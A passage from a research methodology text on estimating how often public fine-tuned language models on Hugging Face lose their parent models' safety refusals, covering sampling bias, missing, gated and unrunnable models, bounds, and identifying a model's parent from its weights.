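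Most existing studies cluster their samples by parent model. Hawkins and colleagues tested two fine-tunes from each of six parents, and the main comparison by Han and Takahashi covered only two families. A researcher who tested even a hundred fine-tunes from each of two families would still have to guess how common unsafe behaviour is in every other family on the hub.

A random draw from the full list avoids the problem, even when some uploaders post far more models than others. In 10a Labs' count, for example, 22 accounts were behind 31% of the originals, so they would supply about 31 of 100 originals drawn at random, in line with their share of the population. The usual standard error remains valid for the models on the list that day.

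A sample with many models can still be too small to support conclusions about next year's uploads if those models come from few uploaders. A single prolific account can stop publishing or change its methods, which changes a large block of models at once. For forecasts, the number of uploaders in the sample therefore matters more than the number of models.

### When a large sample does worse than a small one

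It is natural to hope that a big enough sample will make up for careless selection. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, proved an identity that shows when this hope fails. For any sample, random or not:

sample average − population average = r × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

The sampling fraction f is the share of the population in the sample, and σ is the standard deviation of the quantity being measured. The remaining term, r, which Meng calls the data defect correlation, is the correlation across the population between being in the sample and having a high value. In a survey of fine-tunes, r is positive if departing models are more likely than others to be tested. Random sampling keeps r close to zero, and closer still in larger populations.

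Meng's main example is the 2016 US presidential election. In a large survey, the correlation between voting for Donald Trump and reporting it was about −0.005. A random sample of size n has a typical error of about σ/√n. Setting that equal to the error in the identity and solving for n gives the size of the random sample that would be just as accurate:

equivalent random sample = f / ((1 − f) × r²)

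With f at 1% and r at 0.005, a survey is about as accurate as a random sample of 400. For eligible American voters, a 1% survey would include about 2.3 million people.

Suppose a company tests 50,000 of the invented hub's 100,000 fine-tunes, and the 18.5% estimate is exactly right. Departing models are slightly easier to find, so the company tests 55% of them and 49% of the others. This difference corresponds to an r of about 0.05. The company would find a prevalence of 20.4%, nearly two percentage points too high. Its 50,000 tests would estimate prevalence about as accurately as 400 random ones.

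The conventional 95% interval around the company's result would extend only about 0.35 points either way and would exclude the true value. Meng calls this the Big Data Paradox, "the more the data, the surer we fool ourselves". A comment quoted in a blog discussion, *unrepresentative big surveys* (2021), attributes the paradox to error bars that account only for sampling error.

Meng began this work after an agency asked whether to trust a 5% survey or an administrative dataset covering 80% of the population. For the hub, the answer depends on r. If r is 0.05, testing 80,000 fine-tunes is about as accurate as testing 1,600 chosen at random, so a random sample of 5,000 would be more accurate. Testing the 80,000 would be more accurate only if r were below about 0.028. The company can't calculate r from its own results because r depends on the models nobody tested.

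### What can be rescued from a sample that wasn't random

Researchers will keep testing the models they find interesting, and their results are still worth using. One way to correct for this selection is post-stratification, which means sorting the tested models into groups afterwards and weighting each group by its known share of the population. The earlier reweighting of Sokhansanj's results by model family was a rough version of this, and it lowered the mean compliance rate from 74% to about 60%.

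Suppose a team tests 300 popular fine-tunes from the invented hub without any random draw.

| Group | Tested | Departures | Share departing | True share in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advertised as uncensored | 150 | 135 | 90% | 90% |
| Role-play | 90 | 36 | 40% | 40% |
| Other | 60 | 12 | 20% | 15% |

The pooled share is 61%. Weighting the groups by their shares of the hub reduces it to 23%, much closer to the true 18.5%. The estimate is still too high because, in this example, popular ordinary models depart slightly more often than obscure ones. Post-stratification assumes that the tested models in each group are like the untested ones, which the sample cannot confirm. Splitting "other" by downloads might help, but only if the team had tested some obscure models.

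Alternatively, researchers can estimate each model's inclusion probability after sampling. They fit a statistical model that predicts, from features in the hub's listing, which fine-tunes ended up in the sample, and use the predicted probabilities in the Horvitz–Thompson formula. Such features at least partly predict popularity. Wu and colleagues extracted 31 features, including the length of the model card and the number of files, removed the redundant ones and trained a classifier on the rest. Given one model from the top tenth by downloads and one from the bottom four fifths, the classifier ranked the popular one higher 86% of the time. But its performance usually dropped when they trained it on one kind of model or uploader and applied it to another, so a statistical model of selection fitted to one part of the hub may not work well for the rest.

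This method assumes that the recorded features account for every link between selection and safety. That assumption fails for Han and Takahashi's sample of fine-tunes, because they deliberately included some models made to be unsafe. The method also can't correct for models that had no chance of being selected.

Meng (2022), in *Building Representative Miniatures out of Non-representative Big Data*, instead extracts a smaller, more representative dataset from a large skewed one. For a collection of tested fine-tunes, that would mean discarding some results from overrepresented groups. Researchers would still have to know which groups are overrepresented, and the smaller dataset couldn't include kinds of model missing from the larger one.

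The safest way to use existing results is to combine them with a new random draw. The team puts all the models that have already been properly tested into a separate stratum, where each has an inclusion probability of 1 and a weight of 1, and draws at random from the rest. This needs no assumption about why earlier researchers chose those models. Suppose they had tested the 60 most popular fine-tunes on the invented hub, which accounted for 80% of downloads. The old results would hardly affect the estimate of P, because 60 models are 0.06% of the population, but they would cover 80% of the weight in P_D. If the team then drew 100 of the remaining models with probability proportional to downloads and found 15 departures, the 95% margin for P_D would be only about 1.4 percentage points.

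## Models that are private, deleted or impossible to test

Testing a random sample from a hub's listing misses some fine-tuned models. Some people never upload theirs, and some uploads disappear before anyone can test them. Some owners require users to request access, and some models that anyone can download won't run. Each of these gaps can bias an estimate of prevalence in either direction, and weighting can't make up for the missing data.

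### Fine-tunes that nobody uploads

Companies have good reason to keep a fine-tune private if they trained it on customer records or plan to sell access to it. Hobbyists who remove a model's refusals often do so to share the result. If that is the usual pattern, public fine-tunes differ in safety from their parent models more often than private ones do. But private fine-tunes could also be the less safe group. A company that fine-tunes a model to take hotel bookings may never check whether it still refuses to write malware, and harmless customer-support data cut refusals sharply in one of the experiments described earlier. Companies also don't keep all their models private. According to 10a Labs, the chatbot company Venice.ai commissioned a new uncensored model from a well-known maker, and other users then repackaged it 73 times on Hugging Face.

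Let u be the public share of all fine-tunes. Prevalence among all of them is then:

P_all = u × P_public + (1 − u) × P_private

In the next table, P_public is 18.5%, the estimate for the invented hub. The middle column covers every possible value of P_private, from 0% to 100%. The last column covers only an assumed range of 5% to 30%.

| Public share of all fine-tunes (u) | P_all, with no assumption | P_all, if P_private is 5% to 30% |
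|---|---|---|
| 90% | 17% to 27% | 17% to 20% |
| 50% | 9% to 59% | 12% to 24% |
| 10% | 2% to 92% | 6% to 29% |

Hub data contain nothing about how private models behave, so they can't narrow these ranges. They don't give the value of u either. Hugging Face could count the private repositories on its servers, but not the fine-tunes that companies keep on their own servers.

Asking developers might help establish how many of them upload nothing, if researchers don't recruit them through a hub. Jiang, Synovic and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse*, interviewed 12 Hugging Face users, most of whom adapted downloaded models to their own tasks. But the researchers invited the people with the most uploads, so the interviews can't be used to estimate that number.

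Researchers who survey a hub should therefore describe their result as the share of public fine-tunes that depart. If they claim anything about fine-tunes in general, they should state the values they assume for u and P_private.

### Why a single listing favours long-lived models

A listing taken on one day contains only the models that have survived until then. If uploads and deletions continue at steady rates, the number of models of any one kind is:

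models on the hub = uploads per month × average lifetime in months

Suppose people upload 900 ordinary fine-tunes and 100 uncensored ones every month, and that ordinary ones stay up for 40 months on average and uncensored ones for 10. The hub will eventually hold 36,000 ordinary fine-tunes and 1,000 uncensored ones, so uncensored models make up 10% of uploads but only 2.7% of the listing. The bias would reverse if people mostly deleted failed experiments and left uncensored models up. The listing is still the right sample for estimating what the hub offers today, but it gives a biased estimate of how often people upload models without safeguards.

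There is little evidence on how often models disappear. Ajibode, Bangash and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Semantic Versioning of Open Pre-trained Language Model Releases on Hugging Face*, rechecked 52,227 language models and could not reach 95 of them (0.2%), which their owners had deleted or renamed. Whether that is a high rate of loss depends on how much time passed before the recheck. Jiang and colleagues failed to copy 186 of 63,182 models (0.3%) within two days, and attributed the failures to renaming.

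Losses can be much larger elsewhere. In one stratum of the GitHub survey in *Methodological Harness in Agentic Software Engineering*, one in seven repositories was no longer accessible. The researchers could guess which way this biased their results but couldn't check.

Missing models bias the estimate if unsafe models disappear at a different rate from the rest. If one in seven unsafe fine-tunes disappeared and all the safe ones stayed, a true prevalence of 18.5% would appear as 16.3%.

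Repeated listings can correct for this. The team lists the hub every day or week, samples from the models that are new since the last listing and downloads them at once, so it can still test them if they later disappear. A long life then gives a model no extra chance of selection. Short-lived models can still slip between two listings. If models of some kind last L days on average, with the same chance of deletion every day, and the team lists the hub every T days, the share it sees at least once is:

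share seen = (L/T) × (1 − e^(−T/L))

For models that last a week on average, daily listings would catch 93%, weekly ones 63% and monthly ones (every 30 days) 23%.

The hub's total size doesn't show how many models have been deleted, because its growth equals uploads minus deletions. Hugging Face grew from 2.67 million models at the end of February 2026 to 3.19 million in late October, or by roughly 2,200 a day. That could mean 2,200 uploads a day and no deletions, or 4,000 uploads and 1,800 deletions. Longpre and colleagues published a weekly download history that runs to August 2025, and checking its model names against a current listing would show which well-used models have since disappeared.

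Names alone aren't enough for such a comparison. Anyone can register the name of a deleted account, as Saraf and Balassiano (2025) showed in *Model Namespace Reuse*, and Hugging Face redirects requests for a model that has moved. A model can also disappear while its page stays up, if the uploader replaces the weights. Ajibode and colleagues found that about 41% of changes to weight files were reflected in neither version names nor documentation.

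### What Hugging Face removes

Hugging Face deletes some models itself. Its content policy, dated 10 April 2025 in ConductAtlas' archived record *Hugging Face Content Policy*, bans illegal content and all sexual material involving minors. It also requires uploaders to take steps beforehand to minimise the risk that a model could generate child sexual abuse or pro-terror material. According to the same record, Hugging Face can respond to violations by requesting changes, removing the content or closing the account.

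The rules on uncensored models are less clear. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reports that the policy prohibits models designed to gain unauthorised access to systems or to generate malicious code. A model that no longer refuses harmful requests wasn't necessarily designed for either purpose. In July 2026, the hub hosted more than 6,500 models with tags such as "uncensored". In early October, Hugging Face took down a model whose name advertised it for offensive cyberattacks. Similar models stayed up, and the company didn't answer questions about why it had removed only that one.

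Enforcement relies heavily on complaints. Hugging Face's *Moderation* page explains that anyone can report a repository, which opens a public discussion. In *Announcing our new Community Policy* (2023), Hugging Face promised to help users and uploaders resolve conflicts together, "intervening only when necessary". Lin and colleagues likewise describe the hub as acting on uncensored models only after users report them. Some removals are temporary, so a repository's absence from a listing doesn't prove it was deleted. In *Illegal or restricted content*, a staff member, no-mad, told the owner of a hosted app that its page was down after a private report, but that the owner could still edit it and have it reinstated after fixing the problem.

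Because the hub removes models in response to complaints, removals probably lower the share of openly uncensored models in a listing but leave up most models that lost their refusals by accident. An upload advertised for hacking is easy to find and report, whereas few people would notice that a medical model had lost its refusals.

Hugging Face doesn't remove every model reported to it. Journalists reporting for Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* sent the company links to image models that appeared to break its rules, and it removed only some of them. In July 2026 the ranking member of the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026) asked Hugging Face how many tools for making nonconsensual intimate images it had removed. A similar count for language models, with the reasons for each removal, would help researchers judge how much moderation affects their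 samples.

Moderation on one hub can also change what is on another. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* describes how users organised to copy image models of real people to Hugging Face after Civitai banned them. Surveys of Hugging Face before and after would have found an increase in these models that came from copying rather than new training.

Some deleted models can still be tested because of such copying. 10a Labs points out that when an original is removed, its repackaged copies remain under other accounts, although these can disappear too, as one large redistributor's did. Lin and colleagues found that 33% of the models they flagged had also spread to five other platforms. If a sampled model disappears before testing, a compressed copy is usually a reasonable substitute, since compression hardly changed compliance in their tests.

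### Models behind an access request

Owners can publish a model's page but withhold its files until a user accepts conditions or gets approval. One of the uncensored models that Stokel-Walker found was gated this way. Companies also gate ordinary models to enforce their licences, so gated models could be safer or less safe than the rest.

It isn't clear how many models are gated. Wu and colleagues used a filter to remove gated, private and broken repositories from their listing, but it removed none of the 66,909 models that had passed their other filters. That is surprising, because Meta requires users to accept a licence before downloading its popular Llama models. The filter may have missed this kind of gating.

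Gated models are easier to deal with than deleted ones, because researchers can accept the conditions or ask for access. They can then report how many owners agreed, refused or never replied. A team that skips gated models should count them as untested rather than quietly replace them with open ones, which would assume that gated and open models behave unsafely equally often.

### Models that download but won't run

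Some repositories contain no weights, and others need software that the uploader didn't specify. A model may also lack a chat template, the format that marks where the user's message ends and the reply begins. Researchers can borrow the parent model's template, but a wrong template can affect whether a model refuses. Very large models are also hard to test, because a model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, needs about two terabytes of memory just to load. Leaving out the largest models would bias a survey towards small ones, which are generally less capable of giving dangerous help.

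Laufer and colleagues found that only about 6% of models were available through Hugging Face's own service, so a survey team has to run nearly everything itself. *Bolo* (2026) reports that many models failed to run with the standard code from Hugging Face's documentation. For every kind of task, a substantial number failed because a software component was missing. All the models tested had above-average downloads, so less-downloaded models may well fail more often.

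An earlier study, *Deep Learning Model Reuse in the HuggingFace Community* (2024), identified a valid model type for only 103,092 of 239,422 repositories (43%). This shows that a listed repository may not contain a model that standard tools can load. However, the study covered every kind of model and recognised only the types in one software library, so the other 57% is not a failure rate for chat models.

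### Worst-case bounds

Suppose a team can't test 20% of its sample, and 18.5% of the models it does test behave unsafely. If none of the untested models behave unsafely, prevalence in the whole sample is 0.8 × 18.5%, or 14.8%. If all of them do, it is 14.8% + 20%, or 34.8%. The true share lies between these two figures, whatever the reason the models couldn't be tested.

More generally, let m be the untested share and P_t the share of tested models that depart. Then:

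(1 − m) × P_t ≤ P ≤ (1 − m) × P_t + m

In a stratified sample, m and P_t must both be weighted shares. The range is always m wide, so a larger sample won't narrow it if the same proportion of models can't be tested. Sampling error widens the range further. For a simple random sample of 300 models, the range of 14.8% to 34.8% would become roughly 11% to 40%.

Assumptions about the untested models can narrow the range.

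| Assumption about the untested 20% | Prevalence |
|---|---|
| None | 14.8% to 34.8% |
| They depart at least as often as tested models | 18.5% to 34.8% |
| They depart between half and twice as often | 16.7% to 22.2% |
| They depart exactly as often | 18.5% |

The "half to twice" assumption is plausible if most failures come from careless packaging, and it cuts the width of the range from 20 points to 5.5. However, the narrower range may no longer contain the true prevalence. If 60% of the untested models depart, prevalence is 26.8%, and no one could detect the mistake from the tested models' results. The assumption in the last row is the strongest, but a team makes it without noticing whenever it drops the failures and reports 18.5%.

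Trying harder to repair a few of the failed models is safer than making an assumption about them. Suppose 60 of 300 models won't run. The team picks 20 of the 60 at random and spends as long as necessary on each. It gets 15 running, and six of those (40%) depart. If the same proportions hold for all 60, 45 can be repaired and 18 of those depart, which adds 6 points to the 14.8%. The remaining 15 models, 5% of the sample, are beyond repair, so the range becomes 20.8% to 25.8%. But the 40% comes from just 15 models, and its uncertainty alone would move both ends of the range by about 4 points either way. *Bolo* suggests that people find the missing components for such repairs and AI agents patch the code.

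The team should also record why each model couldn't be tested, because some of these models don't belong in the population. A repository without weights can't help anyone do harm, so a survey can reasonably exclude it. If 12 of the 20 untested models per 100 in the original example were such repositories, excluding them would leave 8 untested models for every 80 tested, and the range would be 16.8% to 25.9%. A model that is too large for the team's computers should stay in, because someone with better hardware can use it.

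### Fine-tunes with no known parent

A fine-tune can run and still be impossible to classify, because the researcher can't assign Y_i without knowing its parent model. *TensorDex* (2026) reports that 74.2% of 2.75 million repositories on Hugging Face in March 2026 had no information about their model family. Some of these aren't derived from another model, so the figure overstates the problem.

Less popular models were also more likely to have no recorded family. It was missing for 54.3% of the most downloaded fifth of models, but for more than 88% of those in the bottom two fifths. A survey limited to models with a recorded family would therefore include popular models almost four times as often as obscure ones.

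The parent model recorded for a fine-tuned model can be wrong, because users often copy the information from another repository. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) also found entries that were useless because they gave a generic name or the path to a folder on the uploader's own computer. In a survey for *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (2026), 36.0% of people who publish models and 22.1% of those who use them said that the link to the parent was often missing.

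Testing the fine-tune alone is enough to classify some of these models. If a departure means a rise in compliance of more than ten percentage points over the parent, a fine-tune that complies with 6% of unsafe requests can't be a departure, because its parent can't have complied with fewer than 0%. A high compliance rate isn't enough to identify a departure without the parent's rate. A fine-tune that complies with 95% is a departure if its parent complied with 20%, but not if its parent complied with 90%.

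For the remaining cases, researchers can look for the parent in the weights. Fine-tuning usually changes each weight only slightly, so a fine-tune stays much closer to its parent than to a model that somebody trained separately. One simple measure is:

distance = ‖W_fine-tune − W_candidate‖ ÷ ‖W_candidate‖

Here W is the list of a model's weights, and ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of their squares. The result is close to 0 for a lightly trained descendant and about 1.4 for two unrelated models with weights of similar size.

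*modelDNA* (2026) presents a free tool that compares samples of a model's weights with a reference database and estimates the probability that the model descends from one in the database. The probabilities are calibrated, meaning that about nine in ten of the matches rated at 90% should be correct. The paper cites at least ten others from 2024 to 2026 in which signs of ancestry survived fine-tuning, merging or compression, and in some cases deliberate rewriting of the weights.

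The tool's designers consider a false accusation worse than a missed match. The same ranking suits a prevalence survey, because a missed match leaves a model unclassified and widens the bounds by a known amount, while a false match produces a wrong value of Y_i that nobody will notice.

Closely related models are the hardest to tell apart by their weights. Suppose a fine-tune complies with 60% of unsafe requests, and its parent, a chat model, complies with 20%. If the researcher instead matches it to the pretrained version of that chat model, which complies with 65%, fine-tuning appears to have lowered compliance by 5 points when it actually raised it by 40. Similar weights also don't show which of two models came first. Upload dates usually do, but if the owner has deleted the parent, the closest surviving relative may be a grandparent or a sibling.

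When a candidate's weights aren't available, a researcher can compare its outputs with those of its suspected parent. The researcher gives both models prompts with many acceptable answers and checks whether they choose the same words more often than unrelated models do. This is weaker evidence than comparing weights, because a model trained on another's answers can imitate it without descending from it. Fine-tuning that removes refusals also changes some of the outputs being compared.

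Combining these methods can narrow the range of the estimate considerably. Suppose 75 of 300 sampled fine-tunes have no recorded parent, which alone would leave a range 25 points wide. If 40 of them comply with fewer than 10% of unsafe requests, those 40 can't be departures under a ten-point threshold. If weight comparisons then identify the parents of 28 others, only seven models remain unclassified, and the range is just over two points wide.
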